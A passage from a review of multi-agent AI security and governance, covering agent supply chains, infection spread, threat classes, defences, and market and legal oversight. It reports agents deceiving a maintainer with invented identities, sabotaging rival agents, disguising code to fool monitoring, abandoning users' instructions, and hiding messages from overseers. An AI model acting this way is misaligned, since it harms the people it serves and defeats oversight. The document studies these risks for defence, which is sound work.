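The layers cover each other's gaps. Tight permissions limit the damage to one buyer, but they don't reveal that a seller's agent has passed on a false cost. Labels can reveal this, as long as every firm preserves them. Filtering and rephrasing wouldn't remove the false cost, because it looks like any other number. To catch it, an agent would have to compare it with a figure from an independent source.

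Tools are becoming harder to review because their number is growing and AI agents write many of them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the share at 55% in January 2026. Among all the servers in Stein's data, old and new, the share was 28%.

These figures count visible traces of AI use. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the traces include records attached to code changes, configuration files for AI coding tools, and changes made from bot accounts. Developers can remove these traces, so the true share may be higher. Some of the rise could come from coding tools labeling their work more often.

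AI assistance may let developers publish tools faster than security teams can review them, though it does not by itself make a tool unsafe. It also creates a monoculture among authors. Anthropic's Claude Code contributed to 69% of the AI-assisted servers, or about 19% of all servers, so a mistake it tends to make could appear in many unrelated tools.

Agents may also attack the software that others rely on. The AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs an agent went outside the permitted scope. According to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*, an agent looked up an open-source project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions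 in the test, and the AI Security Institute published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October 2026.

The maintainer read the submitted code and refused it, which stopped the attack. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm. Human review of this kind is hard to sustain as submissions increase.

### Public signals

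Agents also read forum posts, product reviews and market prices, so an attacker can post an instruction without knowing which agents will find it. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that recorded 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Sixty of them were duplicates from one participant. The platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could make a post malicious after someone had checked it. It is unknown how many agents obeyed the injected instructions.

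An agent can mislead others by manipulating a public signal, without using any hidden text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a simulation by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market. Protection against prompt injection would not have helped those traders, because they were reading the genuine benchmark from its usual source.

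Public signals are also hard to withdraw. The calculator's operator can take it offline and warn its registered users, but a forum usually has no list of the agents that have read a post.

### When an outbreak grows

A simple model shows when an infection is likely to keep spreading. If each compromised agent contacts c others, and each contact has a probability p of passing on the infection, the expected number of new infections per compromised agent is

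R = c × p

If p is 15%, 5 contacts give an R of 0.75, and the outbreak tends to shrink. With 10 contacts, R is 1.5 and the outbreak can grow. The table gives the average number of new infections in each round of these illustrative outbreaks.

| Round | 5 contacts (R = 0.75) | 10 contacts (R = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

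With 5 contacts, each infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others, and the outbreak reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents in total, including the first. With 10 contacts, each infects an average of 1.5 others, and the outbreak reaches an average of 171 agents by the tenth round. Growth like this can carry an attack to a huge population in few steps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could infect up to a million agents. If the number of new infections doubles every round, it passes a million in round 20.

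An R above one does not guarantee a large outbreak. With 10 contacts and a p of 15%, there is a 20% chance that the first agent infects nobody, and a 37% chance that the outbreak dies out at some point. Defences don't have to be perfect to bring R below one. Reducing p to 9%, or the number of contacts to 6, lowers R to 0.9.

The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, which can make it badly underestimate R. Suppose 99% of agents have 4 contacts and 1% have 100. The average is about 5, so the model gives an R of 0.74. But an infection is 25 times as likely to reach an agent with 100 contacts as one with 4, and about a fifth of all contacts lead to one of these hubs. If contacts are otherwise random, a newly infected agent has an average of about 22 contacts besides the one that infected it. R is then about 3.3, and the outbreak can grow. Protecting the hubs would reduce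 the spread more than protecting the same number of ordinary agents.

The model also assumes that an attack succeeds or fails independently at each contact. In a monoculture, the 15% might instead be the chance that an attack works on the one AI model that every agent uses. An attack would then fail completely 85% of the time and spread to every agent it could reach the other 15%. R would still be 1.5 with 10 contacts, but large outbreaks would be rarer and much worse.

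The model also measures spread in rounds, which might take seconds or days, rather than in time. It leaves out repairs, reinfection from stored memories and the falling number of uninfected agents. It fits malicious instructions better than false beliefs, because agents that defer to a majority may accept a claim only after several peers have repeated it. The chance of transmission would then rise as the claim spread.

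### The case for a separate field

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that such problems need a field of their own, which they call multi-agent security. Their main reason is that safe agents can form an unsafe system. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model whose safeguards had been removed. The capable model handled the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and the weaker one handled the openly harmful parts. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

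Existing fields each cover part of the problem. Cryptographers can protect computations between parties that distrust each other, but their methods assume fixed protocols rather than free conversation. AI security research has concentrated on attacks against a single model. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues combine these concerns in ten classes of threat.

| Threat class | What can happen |
|---|---|
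| Privacy and information integrity | Confidential data leaks through the summaries and plans that agents exchange |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate secretly or hide stolen data in ordinary-looking messages |
| Exploitation | An agent uses better data, more computing power or others' trust at their expense |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or pool what each has learned |
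| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker combines models with different skills and safeguards |
| Overseer attacks | Agents deceive or compromise the systems that supervise them |
| Cascade attacks | A local compromise spreads through the system |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with competing goals exhaust a resource or escalate a dispute |
| Physical and embodied attacks | One compromised robot corrupts the map that a whole fleet uses |
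| Sociotechnical threats | Groups of agents manipulate people, for example by faking independent agreement |

The classes overlap, since a swarm could both steal data and start a cascade. The paper therefore also describes attacks along eight dimensions: how detectable they are, where they occur, whether they spread, whether they combine several steps, how long they take, whether anyone can trace them, whether an attacker is involved, and whether the harm is reversible. These dimensions help a defender choose a response. If a password leaks, for example, cancelling it prevents further misuse but cannot make it secret again.

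One objection is that worms, floods of automated traffic and manipulated insiders are old problems. The paper acknowledges that its classes partly overlap with conventional cybersecurity. It also aims to anticipate threats that are not yet common, so its list doesn't show how often each threat occurs. In March 2026, Stein similarly described the large-scale structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical.

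The need to test agents in combination is the stronger argument for a separate field. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which are long out of date, so their 43% figure is weak evidence about current systems. It still shows how much can be missed when agents are tested separately.

### What security costs

Security measures can make agents less useful. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, in which a model paraphrased the agents' messages to disrupt any hidden signals. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to build small programs, mostly games, without paraphrasing, but in only 3 or 4 with it, depending on the method. Some hidden channels still survived. Reid and colleagues also list paraphrasing as a defence against infection, so a firm that adopts it should measure how it affects ordinary work. It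 may do less harm to a chair order with fixed fields than to software, where exact wording matters more.

Other defences interfere much less with harmless requests. Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, where an infection could end in an explosion. They gave agents a "vaccine", a false memory of having refused a malicious request. The share of runs that ended safely rose from 76.7% without a vaccine to 90.0% with a version in which the agent also remembered warning its colleagues. Agents given this version accepted unusual but harmless requests about as often as before. The percentages correspond to 23 and 27 out of 30, so each may come from as few as 30 runs, in which case the improvement could be due to chance.

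A more thorough approach limits what the model can control. In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model plans the task from the user's request and never reads untrusted content. A second model reads that content but can't use tools. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against security rules. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, and its task performance stayed comparable. Extending this protection to many agents is still an open problem, because one agent's trusted request may be another agent's untrusted output.

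Security goals can also conflict with one another. Reading every message between agents may reveal an infection, but it also exposes their principals' confidential business. Cryptographic keys that prove agents' identities make impersonation harder, but colluding agents can use the same keys to better secure their hidden messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that many governance proposals depend on such keys. They argue that some threats may be impossible to detect even with full access to the messages, so operators also need limits on permissions and resources that reduce the worst possible harm even if an attack goes unnoticed.

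### What researchers have tested

A September 2026 review by Baek and colleagues, covering 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, compares the threats that researchers have described with those they have tested. It maps threats along four dimensions. A poisoned tool description in a calculator, for example, could be labeled on each dimension.

| Dimension | Question | Illustrative label |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Which part of the system does the attack affect? | Reasoning and tool use |
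| Boundary | Where does it enter or spread? | Between an agent and an outside tool |
| Security property | Which protection fails? | Integrity |
| Architecture | In what kind of system have researchers tested it? | Single agent |

A threat can have several labels in each dimension, so the map can connect an entry point with a consequence elsewhere. But it does not record the order of events or what caused what, so two attacks that unfold in opposite directions could have the same labels. Tracing a cascade requires more information, such as a graph of the dependencies between components.

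The paper's evidence from actual tests comes from 11 benchmarks and 22 selected studies that each ran at least one attack and published code, data, prompts or similar material. Most of this evidence concerns attacks on prompts and reasoning, memory or tools, usually with a single agent. Less of it covers complex groups of agents, interactions with people, or attacks that persist or develop slowly.

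The sample supports a claim only about these studies, not the whole field, as the authors stress. For example, researchers who test networks of agents might publish their code less often, and the selection would then leave out their studies. The *SoK* survey found 44 evaluation studies of multi-agent security, so there is clearly more work on such systems. Ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with the 22 selected studies, so the benchmarks do not independently confirm the pattern. Public code lets others inspect an experiment but does not show that anyone has reproduced the result.

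Even so, the review is useful to a firm that wants to rely on published tests. Most of the attacks in this sample that the firm could examine and rerun would show how one agent behaves, but would show little about what happens when that agent's output reaches a supplier.

### Research needed

Researchers need to test attacks on realistic networks, in which agents have different owners, models and permissions, and a few tools are heavily used. Two recent benchmarks make a start. PEAR tests systems in which one agent plans and another executes, and TAMAS covers six kinds of attack, including impersonation and collusion. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most security benchmarks record only whether an attack or task succeeded. To estimate R for a real network, researchers would also have to record who contacted whom and how often contact passed on the infection. The rate of transmission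 between copies of one model may differ greatly from the rate between different models.

Containment needs its own tests. Operators can disconnect part of a network, stop agents or restore an earlier state, but an infection may return if it survives in an agent's memory or a shared file. A useful test would measure how long operators take to find and clean the last affected agent, and how much legitimate work stops in the meantime. Breaches can also damage trust and markets long after the systems are repaired.

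Some actions cannot be undone. The AI Security Institute counted 46 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Many of the tools were designed for cryptocurrency, where transfers may be irreversible. For such tools, a delay before payment may help more than a fast recovery afterwards.

Better provenance (a verifiable record of where a tool or piece of data came from and how it has changed) would help with rug pulls. If developers signed every version of a tool, an agent could refuse to run a new version until the agent's owner approved it. But a signature only identifies the publisher and cannot show that the tool is safe. Provenance is harder to track for information that agents summarise and combine, because a summary may have dozens of sources and complete records can take up a lot of storage. Researchers have to work out which records investigators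 need.

Finally, defences need to be tested against attackers who know how the defences work and can change tactics. A filter that stops every attack on a fixed list may fail as soon as an attacker rewords one. But getting past a defence can also weaken the attack. Wang and Wellman, whose work Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss, studied spoofing, a trick that misleads other traders about the state of the market. The manipulator could adapt to evade detectors as they improved, but each adaptation made the spoofing less effective. Judged only by whether the attacker escaped detection, those detectors would have seemed to fail, even though they reduced the harm.

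## Governance: attribution, authority and oversight across organisations

Limits on identities, caps on trading and signed software versions protect an ecosystem only if someone has the authority to impose them and can tell whether agents comply. Governance covers that authority, the records it depends on and the people who can intervene. It is a remedy for failures of trust, markets and security, but it can also fail, for example if a registry issues a thousand identities to one person or a tired reviewer approves orders without reading them.

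### Three tiers of shared authority

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who can act | Basis of trust | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation owns every agent | The owner | The owner knows where each agent came from | Misread hand-offs, errors that pass from agent to agent, leaks of private context, sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops |
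| Several organisations under shared rules | Each owner for its own agents; the participants or a platform for what passes between them | The shared agreement and infrastructure | Collusion, deceptive bargaining, deals that no principal approved, records that do not join up |
| No common authority | Each owner for its own agents; anything more takes voluntary collective action | Verification, or no trust at all | Sybil attacks, capture of shared registries, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown |

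The risks accumulate down the table, while each owner controls a smaller part of the system.

International aviation shows how the middle tier can work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's framework. Similarly, a marketplace's terms govern a chair order placed through it.

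A firm's tier depends on where it lets its agents operate, not on how capable they are. But an agent can change tier without its owner's approval. For example, if a seller's agent persuades the buyer's agent to follow a link and finish the negotiation on another messaging service, the marketplace's logs and dispute procedure no longer cover the deal.

Where there is no common authority, a firm can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty could do little with it, as when a retailer's agent only answers questions from a product catalogue. The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies run identity registries and reputation systems, and agents that adopt the same voluntary standards can check one another. This would allow much more useful agents, but the infrastructure is immature. The evidence is also thinnest for this tier. Reid and colleagues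 give theoretical reasons to expect that agents could capture the registries they depend on, but nobody has observed this on a large scale.

### One order through three firms

Reid and colleagues focus on four practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. An example order shows where each can fail.

On Monday, an office manager authorises an agent to spend up to $3,000 on twenty chairs. The agent delegates the job to a sourcing service, whose agent checks its authority that day and negotiates with a manufacturer's agent. On Wednesday, the manager cuts the limit to $1,500 because half the staff will work from home. The firm's access system records the change, but the sourcing agent does not check its authority again. On Thursday, it orders the chairs for $2,900, and the manufacturer ships them. Reid and colleagues describe a similar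 case involving two firms, in which a buyer of server hardware lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 and its own agent closes a deal above the new limit.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Inside one firm, this mostly requires good record-keeping. Here, the buyer's log shows a limit of $1,500, the sourcing service's log shows a valid limit of $3,000, and the manufacturer's log shows an ordinary order. All three logs are accurate, and each seems to clear the firm that kept it. An investigator can combine them only if the firms identify agents in compatible ways and can show that nobody has altered the entries. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the firm to one account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the action took place.

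The records may also not show who was responsible. If the sourcing service runs all its agents through one shared account, its log may show the account but not the employee responsible for the order.

Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within a mandate from its principal. It failed for this order because the new limit never reached the agent spending the money. Agents can reduce this risk by rechecking their authority before each consequential action and delegating less authority than they hold. For example, the buyer's agent could have let the sourcing agent negotiate but kept the right to approve the final price.

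Delegation can also create a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. Suppose the sourcing agent has no access to the buyer's bank account and asks the buyer's payment agent for a deposit. If the payment agent treats a request from a business partner as already approved, the restriction on the sourcing agent has no effect. Language models are prone to this mistake because they are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The risk increases when firms use the same term differently. "Authorised" might mean that a manager has approved the price in one firm's system, but only that the agent may negotiate in another's.

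Once the chairs have left the factory, the buyer can't reverse the order alone. A waiting period before orders become final would give the manager time to notice the mistake. Requiring both agents to issue a structured summary of the terms before committing would also help.

Oversight means that the people responsible for agents can see and understand what the agents are doing, and intervene. The volume of activity makes this difficult. Suppose the sourcing service handles 6,000 orders a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 240 in eight hours, so the service needs 25 reviewers to check every order. If only the 2% of orders that are large or hard to reverse need approval, one reviewer can check all 120. But people who approve long queues of mostly correct decisions tend to stop looking closely. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend adding known errors to the queue and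 measuring how many the reviewers catch.

Careful review inside each firm can still miss a pattern across firms. If the sourcing agent makes the same mistake for hundreds of clients, each client sees one odd order. A marketplace can require its members to report incidents and can look for patterns in the reports, but nobody can require such reports on the open internet. Agents also can't be relied on to report or stop each other. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was no evidence that any of them tried to do either, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

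Evaluation means checking whether a system is fit for its purpose, before and after deployment. Each firm in the chain can test its own agent, but none can put the other two firms' agents into its test environment. The buyer could build stand-ins from copies of its own agent, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled the real ones. A joint test in which someone lowered the spending limit halfway through a negotiation could have exposed the fault. Even a joint test goes out of date, because six months later the chain may face many more rival agents with different tactics.

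### When agents' instructions conflict

The three agents in the chair order were trying to complete the same purchase, whereas Anthropic tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. In each episode, three copies of one model had to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents over four hours.

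With every model, the agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose, and they turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would treat it as that agent's own program.

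Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. These outcomes make the Mythos models look more peaceful than they were, because their agents often locked out the others before reversing course and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

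In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents organised a tournament to compare the program's performance in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but no user had agreed to the tournament.

The setting made sabotage easy because agents had administrator rights that let them lock each other out. Narrower permissions would have prevented some of the attacks, but not the conflict. Each episode used copies of a single Anthropic model, so the results may not apply to agents from different developers.

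Every agent in the experiment was following a legitimate instruction, so knowing which one attacked first would not have settled which language to use. Only someone with authority over all three tasks could have decided that. Within one firm, a manager can decide, but separate firms have to agree on a procedure in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend a clause specifying an authoritative way to resolve disputes, because otherwise each principal can claim that its own agent acted correctly.

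The experiment suggests two further rules. Agents should have to leave the disputed resource unchanged until someone settles the dispute, because otherwise the fastest agent may win by default. They should also need their principals' consent before they bargain away an instruction.

### Identity, bonds and market rules

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building this kind of authority into the markets where agents trade. They worry that a network of specialised agents could jointly reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent had it. Developers who tested only individual agents might not notice. The paper's four proposed layers of defence are market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. The layers protect best when their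 failures are largely uncorrelated.

Every agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it could trade. This would also apply to agents created by other agents. If the sourcing service's agent started a sub-agent to compare prices, the sub-agent's actions would still be traceable to the company.

An agent would also have to place a bond in escrow before accepting a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. A bond can deter fraud even by an owner who plans to disappear after one sale and so does not care about a bad rating.

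Other market rules would make agents pay for the harm they cause to bystanders. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new, because the duplicates make searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to abnormal activity in stages, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential trading.

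### Rules that agents have a reason to follow

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, build on this proposal and focus on enforcement. They begin with the three failure modes that Hammond and colleagues distinguish: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination works against the agents' own goals, so common standards can reduce it. They argue that collusion and conflict follow from incentives, because agents that maximise their own utility will drift towards harmful conduct when it benefits them, regardless of their safety training.

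Anthropic's sabotage experiment supports only part of this claim. Incentives mattered, since incompatible goals led to sabotage with every model. But the models' dispositions also mattered. With the same incentives, some models' conflicts almost always ended in a truce, while others' mostly ended in force or deadlock.

The remedy in *Institutional AI* is to change which conduct pays. Let u be an agent's payoff and S the sanction for breaking a rule. The payoff for breaking the rule becomes

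u′ = u − S

An agent that gains Δu by breaking the rule ends up worse off whenever S > Δu. When S exceeds the largest gain available to any agent, compliance is an equilibrium, so no agent can do better by breaking the rule while the others comply.

This calculation assumes that monitors catch every violation. If they catch only a share p, the expected sanction is pS, so S must exceed Δu / p. Suppose a seller's agent can gain $500 by padding an invoice. A fine just above $500 is enough if detection is certain, but it must be above $5,000 if monitors catch one case in ten.

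The condition also doesn't cover collusion, because it applies only to agents that act alone. When both chair sellers sell at cost, one that raises its price alone loses every order, so even a $1 fine meets the condition. But if both raise their prices to $150, each earns $2,500 a day. A fine for collusion has to exceed what each member gains when they all break the rule together.

Pierucci and colleagues organise sanctions in a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, a seller's agent starts as active and can then be warned, fined and suspended if violations continue. Each of these standings has its own route back to active, such as a period of compliance after a warning. A public manifest lists the rules. One program checks agents' actions and messages against it, and another imposes the sanctions. If the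 graph had only two standings, active and suspended, a minor pricing anomaly might bring the same penalty as a cartel.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking such a graph is much easier than checking the agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact badly. The graph needs checking only once, after which the monitor tracks a thousand standings. But this comparison leaves out much of the monitor's work. The monitor can spot matching price rises by two sellers only if it compares the sellers, so detecting collusion requires at least some of the comparisons that the graph was meant to avoid.

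The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want all rules, standings and transitions to be public so owners and auditors can verify them. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers for intervention, because agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. A market could combine the two approaches by publishing its rules and penalties while keeping its detection methods secret. Owners would then need an independent appeal body that could examine the evidence against their agents.

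*Institutional AI* itself is theoretical, although a companion study tested published rules on simulated pricing agents.

### Cost, power and participation

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This works only if buyers will pay for safety, and they are least likely to do so when the harm falls on someone else. Bonds favour large firms. If a marketplace demanded a $5,000 bond for each open order, a seller with twenty open orders would have $100,000 tied up, which an established retailer could afford more easily than a newcomer.

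Enforcement also concentrates power. Whoever controls the identity registry can shut a firm out of the market by revoking its agents' identities. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a sufficiently capable group of agents, could take control of this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. They propose limits on the computing power and influence that any one group can accumulate, but someone has to enforce those limits too. They also call for several independent overseers, which would make a takeover harder but could slow the response to an emergency.

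Voluntary rules avoid some of this concentration but give an advantage to those who ignore them. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026, with Harry Law) gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten bring home the catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. People who host their own agents may have no one to issue identities to them. An agent without a lasting identity can cheat one counterparty and approach the next under a different name.

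Voluntary measures can still be widely adopted when they cost little. Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates for secure websites, helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Reid and colleagues see it as the closest precedent for agent identity. Marketplaces and payment networks could also refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Such a rule would be harder to enforce on ordinary store pages, where most agent purchases took place in late 2026, because an agent there can pass as a human shopper.

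### What law and official guidance cover

Legal claims for harm usually require an identifiable person or company to hold responsible. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, conclude that the law of agency, product liability and contract gives only partial guidance when AI agents act under delegated authority. The word "agent" is itself misleading, because in law it means someone whom a principal has authorised to act and who may bind that principal, while in computing it describes only how a program works.

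Some existing law does apply to interactions between agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The buyer in the chair order therefore can't void the purchase merely because software arranged it. But the Act has no rule for dividing the loss among the buyer, the sourcing service and the manufacturer.

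Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. This ban could apply to sellers whose agents negotiate a minimum price in a private channel. The law generally lets a seller independently match a rival's public price, even if buyers end up paying just as much.

Other rules focus on one system or one organisation. Product liability usually requires a defective product, but a harmful interaction may involve several products that each work as designed. The EU's AI Act, which does not yet fully apply, places most of its duties on the provider or deployer of a particular AI system or model. Such duties may make each agent safer without making anyone responsible for the whole chain.

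Official guidance has a similar focus. Reid and colleagues list two documents as guidance on single agents, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They do draw on the Singapore framework for one measure that crosses organisational boundaries, mapping the data that firms' agents exchange and checking it against each firm's obligations. Their study covers interaction between agents in far more detail, but it makes no policy recommendations and is not binding.

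The clearest gap arises when many reasonable actions together cause harm and the victim has no decisive contributor to sue. Reid and colleagues leave open whether courts and regulators can close this gap by extending general legal principles or will need new law.

### Research needed

Attribution is hardest when no single agent is at fault. Suppose three firms in a supply chain each add 10% to an order as a safety margin. An order for 100 chairs grows to 110, then 121, then 133, and overflows a warehouse that holds 125. If any one firm had left out its margin, the total would have been 121, which would have fitted. A test of whether the harm would have happened without a given firm's margin therefore implicates all three, although each margin alone would have been harmless.

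Researchers need ways to recognise such cases and divide responsibility for them. One approach is to rerun the events with one agent's action changed. Agents can behave differently each time, so this would take many reruns. Investigators would also need access to other firms' agents.

The technical standards for identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Revoking a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, but they are awkward for agents that run for months. Trials should measure how long an agent can keep trading after its owner withdraws its authority. They should also include agents from several vendors, whose identity systems may not work together.

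Liability rules need to cover groups that form for a single task. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a company liable without first dividing the blame among its employees. But the three firms in the chair order never formed a company, and their agents may never work together again. Legal researchers could compare rules that share losses equally, in proportion to each firm's control over the task, or through compulsory insurance. Insurers would need data on losses to set prices, but Reid and colleagues note that firms seldom publish the failures they find internally.

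Evaluating whole systems requires shared test environments in which different owners' agents can interact for long periods. The number of situations to test grows quickly. Ten agents with five possible states each have almost 9.8 million combinations, and the same starting point may lead to different results. Researchers therefore need to find out which simplified tests predict what happens in deployment.

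These tests should include the people and organisations that are supposed to intervene. If a failure spread across several marketplaces and registries, no single operator could stop it. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan a joint halt, and that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting. An exercise could measure how long the operators take to agree on a halt and how far the failure spreads in the meantime.

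## How failures in one domain cause failures in another

A security breach can stop trade even among agents that the attacker never touched, because a buyer's agent often can't tell which sellers are affected. Suppose the buyer gains G from an order if the seller is honest and loses L if it isn't, and let p be the probability that the seller is honest. The order is worthwhile on average only if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (L + G)

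For example, a buyer might pay $18 for a box of printer paper that is worth $20 to them. The buyer gains $2 if the seller is honest and loses $18 if the seller takes the money and ships nothing. The buyer therefore expects to gain only if the probability that the seller is honest is above a threshold of 18/20, or 0.90.

Suppose a buyer gains $2 on an order from an honest seller's agent and loses $18 on an order from a dishonest one. If 95% of sellers' agents are honest, the average order earns the buyer 0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $18 = $1.00. An attacker then takes over 8% of the honest agents and makes them keep payments without shipping. The honest share falls to 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, and the average order now loses the buyer $0.52. Buyers' agents stop ordering from all sellers, including the honest ones.

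Trade stops abruptly once the attacker has taken over more than 5.3% of the honest agents, because an order then loses money. At 5%, an order would still have been worth about 5 cents. Markets where buyers gain little from each order are the most fragile. If the same paper cost $12, the threshold would be only 0.60 and trade would easily survive the breach. Collusion that raises prices can therefore make a market less able to withstand an attack.

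### What it costs to restart trade

Buyers' agents can resume trading if they check sellers first. If a check costs v and exposes a share d of bad sellers without rejecting any honest ones, the average value of considering a seller is

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − v

Suppose a check costs $1 and exposes 90% of bad sellers. After the breach, an order with this check is worth $0.52 to the buyer on average, which is enough for trade to resume but only about half the $1.00 it was worth before. Before the breach, the same check would have cut that value to $0.81, so a sensible buyer would have skipped it. After the breach, a free check would only have to expose 23% of bad sellers to make trade worthwhile again.

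*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, predicts that agents will adopt verification first where transactions are frequent and valuable. The arithmetic above is consistent with this. A $1 check uses up most of the benefit of an $18 order but hardly matters for a $3,000 one, and a buyer who returns to the same seller may not need to repeat it. That saving disappears if a lax registry lets sellers cheaply replace their identities, which makes recovery from a breach more expensive.

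### Honest sellers may leave first

Buyers might offer less for the paper instead of refusing to buy it. If they can't tell sellers apart, they will pay at most $20 × p, which is $17.48 after the breach. Honest sellers have to buy the paper they ship, while fraudulent ones have almost no costs. Suppose a box costs $17.60 for 300 of the 874 honest sellers left among 1,000, $17 for another 300, and $15 for the other 274.

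| Event | Honest sellers | Dishonest sellers | Most that buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | 950 | 50 | $19.00 |
| After the breach | 874 | 126 | $17.48 |
| Sellers with costs of $17.60 leave | 574 | 126 | $16.40 |
| Sellers with costs of $17 leave | 274 | 126 | $13.70 |
| Sellers with costs of $15 leave | 0 | 126 | $0 |

Each time an honest seller leaves, the remaining sellers become less trustworthy on average, which lowers the price again. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using defective used cars, or "lemons", as his example. Honest sellers can escape it if they can prove their honesty, because buyers will then pay them more than they pay other sellers.

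*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' claims about their own abilities. An agent may exaggerate its abilities because it sincerely overestimates them, and defences designed to catch attackers would miss it. The paper concludes that screening helps only once its burden on an agent exceeds what the agent gains by overclaiming.

### How agents react to a failure

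Language-model agents become more careful after a partner fails, though not always towards the right partner. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), teams of four agents played an escape game in which each agent knew one part of a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, but an agent that submitted a wrong password died, so an agent that stopped checking was trusting its teammates to be right. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

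With a reliable fourth agent, four of the six models made 60% to 85% fewer checks than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 for its copy without memory. When the fourth agent played three good games and then failed twice, Opus averaged 2.5.

After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, compared with 7% for copies without memory. Opus spread its extra checks across the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. A buyer's agent that reacted like Opus would respond to a breach at one seller by checking the other sellers more too.

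The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, the same share as for a partner that never failed. A breach that causes many failures at once might therefore do more lasting damage than the same number of scattered failures.

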